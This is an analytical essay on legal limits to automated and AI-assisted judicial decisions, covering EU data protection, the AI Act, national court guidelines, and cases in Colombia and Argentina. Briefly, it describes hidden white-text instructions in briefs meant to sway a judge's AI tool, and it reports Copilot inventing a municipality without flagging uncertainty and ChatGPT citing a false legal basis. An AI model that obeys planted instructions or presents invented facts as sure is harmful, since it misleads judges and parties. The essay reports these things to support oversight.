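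The French Parliament allowed some fully automated administrative decisions that year, while the rule for courts stayed in force. The Constitutional Council accepted this, but held that an administration may not rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval.

The rule's wording has since changed. The justice ministry quoted the modern version in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, when the rule was still Article 10 of the act. It became Article 47 after a general rewriting in December 2018. The rule still forbids using a profile as a ground, and it still does not contain the word "sole". But the 1978 text covered processing that defined a person's "profile or personality", while the modern one covers processing intended to evaluate "certain aspects of the personality". A prosecutor could now argue,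 as he hardly could have under the 1978 text, that a score calculated from age and arrests predicts what Novak will do without evaluating his personality. That argument seems weak, because people who call someone likely to reoffend are usually describing his character.

### "Solely" in European law

The European Union's first data protection directive, in 1995, adopted the weaker French idea and applied it to decisions of every kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

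Article 22 binds anyone who determines how and why to process personal data, including companies, public bodies and civil courts. It has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their own side and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

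The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts when they process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A person's consent does not lift the prohibition, which is sensible because someone in custody can hardly refuse freely. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, even if a human makes the decision.

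Directives take effect mainly through national legislation, and this one allows member states to adopt stricter protections, as France did. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement No CL104*, proposed repeating the old distinction in the criminal justice part of the French act, and the committee adopted the amendment. Under it, a profile may not be a ground for a court decision or the sole ground for any other decision. The stricter rule would therefore protect Novak in a French criminal court, but a prosecutor deciding whether to charge him could probably give a score some weight.

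People disagree about how much a human must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Europe's data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But those authorities do not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant who thinks the judge merely copied a score will normally have to raise that on appeal.

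### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The leading case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay based on how a group with similar characteristics has behaved, which is roughly how COMPAS works. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

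The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice held that it can in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

The judges began with Article 22's three conditions, which require a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble states that the word may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges thought this broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found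 that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges concluded that a score that plays such "a determining role" affects the person significantly, so SCHUFA had made an automated decision by producing it.

The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and escape Article 22. OQ would then have no right to learn from SCHUFA how it had assessed her, and the bank could not tell her because it generally didn't know.

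The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, whether or not the person invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. Germany had a statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient authorisation, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

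The reasoning about effects is open to criticism. Whether a calculation counts as a decision depends on whether banks follow it, and an agency with thousands of customers may not know which of them do. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The answer might have been different if that court had found that banks refused only half the applicants with low scores, and the ruling sets no threshold. It also gives little guidance on how much human control takes a decision outside Article 22, which De Cooman lists among the main controversies over the article. The Court did not have to examine what the bank's staff did, because it found the decision one step earlier, in the agency's calculation.

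In *Loomis*, the court relied mostly on the judge's statement that the score had changed nothing, whereas the Court of Justice relied on what recipients of the score usually do. A defence lawyer could use case files to study how judges usually respond to a score. If judges in some city refused release to 95 percent of the defendants whom a tool rated high risk and to 20 percent of the others, one judge's assurance that the score had changed nothing would not explain the difference.

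It would not prove reliance, however, because long criminal records may explain both the "high" label and the refusals. A better test would compare defendants with nearly identical records who scored just above and just below the "high" threshold. If refusals jumped at the threshold, the label would be the likely cause.

### What the person may learn about the score

The next important ruling concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was nonetheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court had already found,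 in a final decision, that the agency owed CK this information. The court enforcing that decision needed to know what the agency had to give her in practice.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it.

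A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

Loomis had received his answers to the COMPAS questionnaire but not the weights the tool gave them. An explanation that met the Austrian standard might have shown him that his score would have been 6 instead of 8 if he had had six earlier arrests instead of twelve. He could then have argued that the tool gave too much weight to old arrests. The explanation would not have shown him whether the formula was well founded, but an expert working for the court might have been able to check that.

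These rulings still mainly concern credit scoring. The French data protection authority's recommendation on lending (CNIL, 2026) includes a section on how Article 22 applies to creditworthiness assessments.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, targets the tool more than the decision. It bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system for assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The preamble's examples of such traits include nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public authorities.

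The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Software that compares Novak's phone records with the time of the burglary would fall under this exception. A score for his future offending fits it badly, because the score concerns crimes that nobody has committed yet. Defenders of the score would have to argue that it isn't based *solely* on profiling, for instance because it uses his convictions. That is plausible, and elsewhere the Act treats some reoffending tools as lawful but high-risk. However, the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the AI Act adopts, covers any automated use of personal data, including convictions, to evaluate someone's behaviour.

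### Novak's refusal of release under each rule

The table applies these rules to the judge who refuses to release Novak. In one version, the judge gives three reasons, including the score. In the other, the judge cites only Novak's record, but judges in that court refuse release almost every time the tool reports a high risk.

| Rule | Score is one of three stated reasons | Judges almost always follow a high score |
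|---|---|---|
| French rule for courts | Forbidden | Hard to prove a breach, because the score is not a stated ground |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Allowed, if the judge really considered the case | Possibly forbidden, unless a law authorises it with safeguards |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does not apply to a criminal court | Does not apply to a criminal court |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Depends on what the score is based on | Depends on what the score is based on |

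The French rule is the strictest about what a judge may write, but it does little about a profile that influences the ruling without being mentioned. The SCHUFA reasoning is stronger there because it depends on the pattern of decisions rather than the stated reasons. The Court of Justice developed that reasoning for the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses nearly the same words, so extending it to risk scores in criminal courts would be a natural step. A government could reply that a judge who hears the defendant in person is unlike a bank processing loan applications.

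If a civil court had instead restricted Novak's contact with his children because of a risk score, Article 22 would apply, and he could also rely on the right to an explanation from the Dun & Bradstreet case. He is worse off as a criminal defendant. The Law Enforcement Directive lets him ask for his data, but it does not list the logic of an automated decision among the things he may obtain. It mentions an explanation only in its preamble, as part of human intervention. He would have to rely on national procedure or the general right to a fair trial to find out how the tool had arrived at "high".

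## Which tasks do the newest rules reserve to the judge?

The French rule on profiles bars courts from basing a decision on one kind of ground, but it doesn't specify who must assess the witnesses or write the reasons. Other rule-makers have reserved the whole decision for a human. Virginia requires a human decision-maker, China's 2022 Opinions on AI in courts leave the ruling to the judge, and court directives in the Argentine province of Chubut forbid judges to delegate it. Since 2025, several legislatures and courts have listed specific tasks that a judge must do personally. The lists are largely the same on verdicts and the credibility of witnesses, but differ on summarising the evidence and drafting the reasons.

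### Article 15 of Italy's AI law

Italy's parliament put its list in a statute, Law 132 of September 23, 2025. Article 15, as printed in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), applies whenever AI is in use in judicial work. It reserves to the *magistrato* every decision on:

- interpreting and applying the law;
- evaluating facts and evidence; and
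- adopting measures, which include judgments and orders.

If Peter Novak, the invented burglar, stood trial in Italy, the judge would have to decide personally whether "dwelling" covers the garage, whether to believe the witness, and whether to convict him. The prosecutor would also have to decide personally whether the evidence justified a charge, because in Italy the word *magistrato* covers prosecutors as well as judges.

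Parliament reserved decisions to the judge, but not the work of preparing them. A program may suggest a reading of "dwelling" or compare the two witness statements, as long as the judge decides what to make of the result. Article 15 doesn't mention reasons. Italy's constitution requires reasons for every judicial measure, so one can argue that adopting a judgment includes explaining it. But a judge who signs a machine's explanation has still formally adopted the measure. The article sets no penalty and doesn't specify whether a judgment made in breach of it is void.

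The rest of Article 15 gives the Ministry of Justice control over the tools. The ministry regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle supporting administrative tasks. Until the EU's AI Act fully applies, it also authorises every trial and use of AI in the ordinary courts. The executive therefore chooses the judges' software, which raises a slight concern about judicial independence, although the constitution already makes the ministry responsible for running court services. The ministry chose Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant built on language models, and began a trial in January 2026.

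### How Italy's judicial council has applied it

The Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), which governs Italy's judges and prosecutors, first advised them on using AI in its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). It ruled out unauthorised AI in judicial work in the strict sense and listed twelve supporting uses it considered acceptable, including hearing calendars, preliminary translations, language corrections to drafts, and standard drafts in simple, repetitive matters for a judge or an assistant to adapt.

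The CSM was more cautious about case-law research. It accepted that a program may help to build a search query and sort the results by topic. But it treated picking out the "most relevant" rulings, suggesting the prevailing interpretation and generating outlines for reasons as riskier, because these can influence the judge's view of the law. Suppose a search for "garage" and "dwelling" finds 200 rulings. If the program lists them all by date, the judge still has to work out how the courts have interpreted the law, but if it shows only the five it ranks highest, it has already done part of that work. The concern is reasonable, but the distinction is hard to maintain because most legal databases have ranked their results for years.

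The council went further in July 2026. L'Indipendente's *La magistratura normalizza l’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes the change as a move from an exploratory phase to an operational one. Under CSM's *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull’uso dell’intelligenza artificiale nell’amministrazione della giustizia* (2026), judges may use Copilot on real case files to:

- classify documents by type and function;
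- analyse the parties' filings to reconstruct their positions;
- summarise judicial documents for classification and archiving;
- compare the parties' positions to identify what the court must decide and what they must prove; and
- fill in standard forms, such as European arrest warrants.

Judges must be trained, work only inside the ministry's closed system and check every output before using it. In structured workflows, such as one the court in Catania developed, the software must stop until the judge approves the step. Judges still may not use AI to formulate the operative part of a judgment (the lines that state the ruling) or entrust it with drafting judicial measures.

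Most of the changes since October concerned privacy. The ministry passed on assurances that Microsoft stores the data in Italy, separates it from other customers' data and doesn't train its models on it. These assurances address confidentiality but not accuracy. In one trial, Copilot was cataloguing lists of real estate and had instructions to use only the documents supplied, but it inserted a municipality that does not exist and did not mark the entry as uncertain. The CSM concluded that standard Copilot is not an adequate long-term solution and asked for a system designed for courts.

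The council widened the permitted uses of a tool it considers structurally flawed, and it is relying on the judge to catch the mistakes. That seems reasonable for a mistake like an invented town, which anyone can find by comparing the list with the file.

The council's advice has limited legal force. In *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all’intelligenza artificiale*, Sanlorenzo (2026) points out that Italian statute defines the disciplinary offences, so a breach of an ethical rule is an offence only if the law makes it one. She describes the 2025 recommendations as guidance and caution. A judge who let Copilot decide a case would also break Article 15, which would be more serious.

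### The EU regulates the tool

The AI Act does not list tasks that a judge must perform. Point 8 of its Annex III classifies tools as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. High-risk systems are lawful, but their makers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, build in human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before selling the systems or putting them into service.

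Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, comes closest to reserving judging to humans. Under it, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the articles but does not create a duty by itself. None of the Act's prohibitions covers an automated judgment as such, so a litigant challenging one would do better to rely on data protection law's rules on automated decisions.

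Article 14 is binding. It requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Because these requirements apply to the design, a system can meet them all even if its user never overrides it.

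Some court tools escape the high-risk category. Recital 61 leaves out purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome, if it is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
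- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The last exemption, for preparatory tasks, could still cover many other systems, because almost all the work before a verdict is preparation for it. A summary of the phone records in Novak's case is preparatory, but if it leaves out the one call that supports his alibi, it may well influence the outcome.

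It is also unclear how the classification applies to general chatbots, because it depends on a system's intended purpose. Microsoft offers Copilot for all kinds of office work, so the ordinary version is presumably not a high-risk court tool. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's duties. Italy's justice ministry could take on those duties if its judges use Copilot to identify the issues in a case.

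None of these high-risk duties applies yet, though the ban on predicting crime solely from a profile does. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and in 2025 the CSM told Italian judges that from that date they could use only certified systems in judicial work. But the technical standards that makers needed to show compliance were not ready in time. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation delaying the duties entered into force on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include court tools. Until then, an Italian judge's use of Copilot depends mainly on Article 15, the ministry's authorisation and the CSM's advice.

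### Quebec's joint guidelines

Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted common rules for their judges on August 31, 2026. Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI for:

- substantive legal reasoning;
- analysing or characterising facts;
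- assessing evidence or credibility;
- determining the outcome; or
- drafting the analysis, justification or ruling in a decision, in whole or in part.

These are formally recommendations, but some of the wording is stronger. According to the English version quoted in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), AI with such a purpose or effect "must not be used". In Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief justices added that generative AI cannot do the judging "même en partie" (even in part).

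Judges may consider using AI for some secondary tasks. It may correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but the rules expressly exclude draft judgments, so this mostly helps with letters and speeches. It may also build a chronology from facts they have already identified, find information in a document they supply, or produce a strictly descriptive summary of testimony or documents.

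The guidelines base this last permission on a distinction between *descriptive* and *normative selection*. Descriptive selection means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way that a reader can check against the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it.

The permission is narrow because judges should not give an AI tool their notes on a pending case or any confidential or identifiable information. They are also advised not to submit recordings or transcription work until the courts have evaluated a tool for it. A judge who wants a summary of the neighbour's testimony against Novak would therefore have very little to upload. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, hardly any material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories.

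Much of this strictness comes from the lack of a secure tool approved for all four courts. The Superior Court had already tested more limited chatbots in a pilot under the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025). Judges could use them for translation, terminology and finding references in statutes and internal documents, but the court configured them to decline requests to draft judgments, interpret texts or summarise large ones. Twenty-two volunteer judges took part, about 11 percent of the bench, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). A refusal built into the software is easier to enforce than a recommendation, but it works only while judges use that software, and the court could only "strongly discourage" them from using anything else.

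In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objected that the courts had listed prohibitions without explaining how to use AI properly. That is a little harsh, since the guidelines contain some practical advice, including a warning that documents from the parties may hide instructions to the AI. A lawyer could put a line of white text in a brief telling the program to favour the defence, and the judge would not see it.

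### India, Brazil, England and Wales, and UNESCO

The best-known Indian rules of 2026, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), are still a draft. They would take effect in the Supreme Court on a date the Chief Justice sets, and a separate clause covers when they would take effect in the High Courts and the courts and tribunals below them. The committee behind the draft took comments until June 20, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft in late November.

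Regulation 20, as reported in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), forbids using AI to reach judicial outcomes, such as judgments and sentences, or to determine the credibility of witnesses. The draft also provides that an algorithm alone may not decide any outcome, including a finding of fact or law, and that AI-generated material may not be the sole basis for one. This second rule would let a judge use a program to assess whether a witness is telling the truth, which the first forbids, as long as the judge had some other ground as well. It has the same weakness as the word "solely" in European data protection law. The final version should settle which rule governs.

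The rules are no clearer on drafting. Telecomlive's *SC’s draft rules allow AI in courts, bar it in decision-making* lists drafting as a permitted use, along with legal research, translation and transcription. The committee may have meant routine orders and letters, but much of the dispute about AI in courts is over what "drafting" covers.

Some Indian High Courts have made their own rules on AI. The Kerala High Court adopted a policy for its district courts in July 2025, which AI Justice Atlas' *India* counts among the first local rules in a country with no dedicated statute. The policy forbids using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool. In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court barred AI from judicial reasoning, drafting orders, preparing judgments, and bail and sentencing considerations, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC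 bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Prasad's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (2026) reports that the court still allows AI for research and some drafting assistance. News Arena India reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court was stricter, telling judicial officers not to use tools such as ChatGPT even for legal research and threatening action against anyone who did.

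Brazil is far more permissive about text. In Resolution 615 of March 2025, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, classified drafting supporting text for judicial decisions as a low-risk use, provided that the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. Tools that evaluate evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk, so courts may use them subject to auditing and monitoring. The CNJ forbids using a language model to decide cases autonomously. It also prohibits systems that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as support for a court decision, which would probably rule out COMPAS.

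In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 is mostly about risk and contains no list of reserved tasks comparable to Italy's. It says AI may be useful for summarising large bodies of text, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for what they issue and must read the underlying documents themselves. They may use generative AI as a secondary tool, and generally do not have to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

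UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts and tribunals in 2025. La Magistratura (2026) discusses them alongside the AI Act and Italian law in its account of the rules for judges. The guidelines are not binding and consist largely of general principles, including human oversight, that each country has to turn into its own rules.

### The rules side by side

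The table combines Italy's statute with the council's advice. "Barred" includes uses that are strongly discouraged, and "with checking" means a human must verify the output. The AI Act and UNESCO's guidelines have no column because neither sorts a judge's tasks this way.

| Component | Italy | Quebec | India (draft) | Brazil | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising the file | With checking | With checking | With checking | With checking | With checking |
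| Summarising evidence | With checking | With checking, if purely descriptive | Unclear | With checking | With checking |
| Legal research | With checking | With checking, in documents the judge supplies | With checking | With checking | Discouraged unless the judge can verify it |
| Finding facts, judging credibility | Barred | Barred | Barred for credibility | With checking, as high-risk | Silent |
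| Interpreting and applying law | Barred | Barred | Barred as the sole basis | With checking, as high-risk | Discouraged |
| Assessing the person | Silent | Barred | Barred in sentencing | Barred for predicting crime | Silent |
| Choosing the outcome | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred if autonomous | Silent |
| Drafting reasons | Barred, except standard drafts in simple matters | Barred | Unclear | With checking | Silent |

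Some of the differences reflect a court's software more than its judges' beliefs about judging. Italian judges may use AI to polish the language of a draft, but Quebec's judges may not show it a draft judgment at all. Italy's ministry supplies a closed system, whereas Quebec's courts had no approved one when they wrote their guidelines, so an Italian draft is less likely to leak. A secure tool would remove the objection about leaks in Quebec, but not the objection Kyrou raised in Australia that an edit for readability can change the legal meaning.

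### Can a program summarise evidence without judging it?

The practical case for allowing summaries is that files can run to thousands of pages, judges already skim and forget, and many rely on a clerk's memo. The CSM argued in 2025 that the main purpose of AI should be to free time for the decision itself. If Copilot saves a judge two hours of sorting documents, she can spend them on the neighbour's testimony.

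The objection is that nobody can shorten a text without deciding what matters. Suppose the neighbour testifies for forty minutes. She says that she recognised Novak under the street lamp, that the lamp had been flickering all week, and that she had left her glasses indoors but needs them only for reading. A half-page summary can't include everything. Whether the flickering belongs in it depends on whether Novak disputes the identification, so deciding to include it is a judgment of relevance. Quebec's distinction between descriptive and normative selection works well for an index or a chronology, but less well the more a program has to leave out.

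Omissions are also harder to catch than inventions. A judge can check each sentence of a summary against the recording, but to find what the summary left out she has to listen to all of it, and by then the summary has saved her little time. Quebec's guidelines acknowledge that checking may cancel out the apparent gains in efficiency. The English requirement to read the underlying documents has the same effect.

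Italy allows programs to identify the issues in dispute, which is riskier than having them summarize one witness's testimony. If a program wrongly lists a point as agreed, the judge may never examine it. People make this mistake too, as Reynolds did in the South African arbitration.

Showing the output to the parties would be a sensible safeguard, because they know the file and have good reason to look for omissions. The American Arbitration Association already does this in its construction cases. The CSM's 2025 conditions for using AI in courts included equal information for the parties and the possibility of contesting outputs. Its 2026 conditions for using Copilot on case files require the judge to check the output but don't require anyone to show it to the lawyers.

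### Who may draft the reasons?

Brazil and Quebec disagree most directly here. The CNJ has a strong practical motive, since it counted roughly 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024, many of them repetitive claims against banks and public agencies. It can also point out that human assistants have drafted judgments for decades. It requires the judge to give the instructions, a condition similar to the facts that saved Reynolds's award in South Africa.

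The argument for a ban is that writing reasons tests the decision. A judge who means to convict Novak may find that she can't explain why the neighbour's identification was reliable. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", and then change their minds. A language model will normally produce a fluent explanation for either verdict, so a judge who asks it for one loses that warning. The explanation may also contain grounds she never considered, and the appeal court would then review reasons that played no part in her verdict.

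A good clerk might tell the judge that the reasoning doesn't work. The judge could ask a language model for the same criticism, but if she has a backlog, she is more likely to ask it for a finished draft.

The order of work probably matters more than who writes the sentences. Quebec's optional checklist includes whether judges formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a record of it. Brazil could require both and still allow machine drafting. The argument that judges work out their reasoning by writing is a strong reason to ban machine drafting for contested convictions, but a weak one for routine claims under settled law, where the judge has little left to work out.

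Both rules are hard to enforce because outsiders don't see how a judge produced the text. The CNJ lets Brazilian judges choose whether to mention in a decision that AI helped write it. According to CFJC Today, the newspaper La Presse found references to non-existent case law in a Quebec judge's decision in March 2026, which raised the suspicion that the judge had used generative AI and made the courts feel more urgency about writing rules.

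## What have courts done when a judge or arbitrator seemed to let a chatbot write the reasons?

Some judges disclose that they used a chatbot, and others leave part of its reply in the text or cite cases that do not exist. A higher court then has to decide whether the ruling can stand, usually without a statute on the subject. Since 2024, courts in Colombia, Argentina and Quebec have reached different results. They disagree mainly about whether they may examine how the reasons were produced or only whether the reasons are sound.

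### A Colombian judge consults ChatGPT

In 2022 a mother in Cartagena, whom the court papers call Blanca, asked her health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's therapies and to pay for his transport to them. When that failed, she filed a *tutela*, a fast claim to protect constitutional rights. A municipal court ruled mostly in her favour, the insurer appealed, and in January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling.

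The judge wrote most of his judgment in the usual way. He stated the position he would take, listed the constitutional provisions, described a 2016 precedent with nearly identical facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's treatment. He then said he would use AI to extend the arguments for the decision he had adopted, and copied in four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5, with its answers. He had asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT answered more or less yes to all four.

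In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the Constitutional Court of Colombia chose on its own initiative to examine a judge's use of ChatGPT, because it was unsure whether the judge or the chatbot had decided an appeal. It held that the judge had decided it and that his judgment was valid, because he had assessed the facts and evidence, applied the law and reached a result before he turned to ChatGPT.

The circuit judge consulted ChatGPT after he had made his decision, so the program cannot have produced it. He also gave his own reasons, and they are complete without the ChatGPT passage. A judge who decides a case alone does not necessarily do this, since he might then have a program write the whole explanation, and the reasons might not be his own.

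The evidence for the order of events was weaker than the court's confidence suggests. A judge can consult a chatbot before deciding and still put its answers at the end of the judgment. Apart from the layout, the court had the judge's own sworn statement that he had made the decision and had used ChatGPT much as he might use a library catalogue to look up a document. Judge Horne in *Loomis* and Reynolds in the South African arbitration had vouched for themselves in the same way. Still, the circuit judge's account is believable, because he had a precedent that practically settled the case and he published his questions when he could have hidden them.

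The court also tested the tool by having three staff members put the judge's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate accounts. One used his exact wording, one first said that a Colombian labour judge was asking, and one posed as a law student. The judge had received a flat yes to his first question, with a reference to Law 1753 of 2015. The staff member who used his wording got the reply that the answer varies by country. The one who mentioned a labour judge got a more detailed reply about Colombia, according to which the exemption could depend on several factors. Law 1753 is a national development plan that does not regulate the exemption, so the judge had published a false legal basis after assuring readers that he had checked the information.

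### What the Colombian ruling forbids

Although the court called the judge's use of ChatGPT improper, it found his decision completely valid. He had respected privacy by giving the program no personal data, but had only partly met his duties of transparency and responsibility. The court said that besides quoting the questions and answers, a judge who uses such a tool must tell the parties, explain how the tool works and where it fails, show what role its output played in the decision, and justify the need for it.

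Judges using a tool that nobody has designed or authorised for Colombian courts may ask it only descriptive questions. The court's examples are what autism spectrum disorder is and which sources to consult for the case law on autistic children's health. Judges must still treat the answers as risky information. They may not ask how to resolve a case, which rules out the circuit judge's question about whether courts should grant a *tutela*.

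Breaking these rules does not void a judgment, but letting an AI decide the case does. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, states in its guide to the ruling (2024) that a decision taken by an AI without a judge's assessment is invalid and violates due process. A Colombian court reviewing a suspicious judgment therefore has to find out whether the judge or an AI decided the case. The Constitutional Court did this by questioning the judge, an option that the next court discussed here apparently did not use.

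### The leftover line in Esquel

In November 2023 somebody broke a window of a flat in the town of Esquel, in Argentina's Chubut province, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 U.S. dollars. In June 2025 a judge sitting alone convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case against him depended on security footage from nearby buildings, which the prosecutors never played at the trial. A police officer who had watched it said he recognised the defendant and his car, and an expert found a strong resemblance, although the images were too poor for a full comparison.

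The defence had objected that it had seen no records of how the police obtained the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the date announced for the examination. The judge rejected both objections in section IV of his judgment. He had left a line directly above that section that reads, in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the three appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel came across the line while checking the defence's complaints about the evidence. They annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. They also sent the file to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal, which supervises judges.

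The Superior Tribunal had issued directives earlier that year that let judges use generative AI to draft documents, summarise information and generate ideas. The directives require a trained person to review everything the AI produces, call for anonymising personal data, and prohibit delegating decisions to it. The trial judge could therefore have used a chatbot lawfully, so the line alone did not prove that he had broken any rule. The appeal judges annulled his judgment anyway, for three somewhat different reasons.

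Judge Carina Estefanía argued that nobody could trace the judge's reasoning without knowing what he had asked the program. She thought that he had probably delegated the decision, and that he had at least failed to supervise the program, since he signed a text that still contained its message to him. She also cited a provision of Chubut's criminal procedure code that forbids judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinate staff and makes the result invalid.

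Judge Martín Zacchino reasoned that the judge who wrote the judgment might have used the program to tidy up his own text, or might have given it data and let it devise the legal solution. Zacchino could not tell which from the judgment, and the program had apparently removed the citations, so he voted to annul the judgment for lack of adequate reasons.

Judge Hernán Dal Verme treated reasons of unknown origin like bare assertions, which the code does not accept as reasons. He asked whether the program had information about the defendant's earlier property offences and whether that had affected its answer. He also checked the oral verdict for an independent explanation that could have saved the judgment, but found only the conclusion. The Colombian court had similarly looked for reasons outside the ChatGPT passage.

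All three votes depend on facts the judges could not know. The word "re-edited" suggests there was an earlier version of section IV, perhaps written by the trial judge himself. He could have explained this, at least in his own favour, but the ruling doesn't mention any attempt to ask him.

The judgment also had a more ordinary defect, which Zacchino noted in a footnote: Section IV wrongly describes the footage as having been played. An appeal court can find such an error by comparing the judgment with the trial record, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the sentence.

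### The Superior Tribunal restores the judgment

The annulment lasted five months. Two prosecutors took the case to the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the appeal court in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*.

They started from the code's general rules on nullity, which allow a court to annul an act only if the irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Suspicion or uncertainty about how a judge prepared a decision is not enough.

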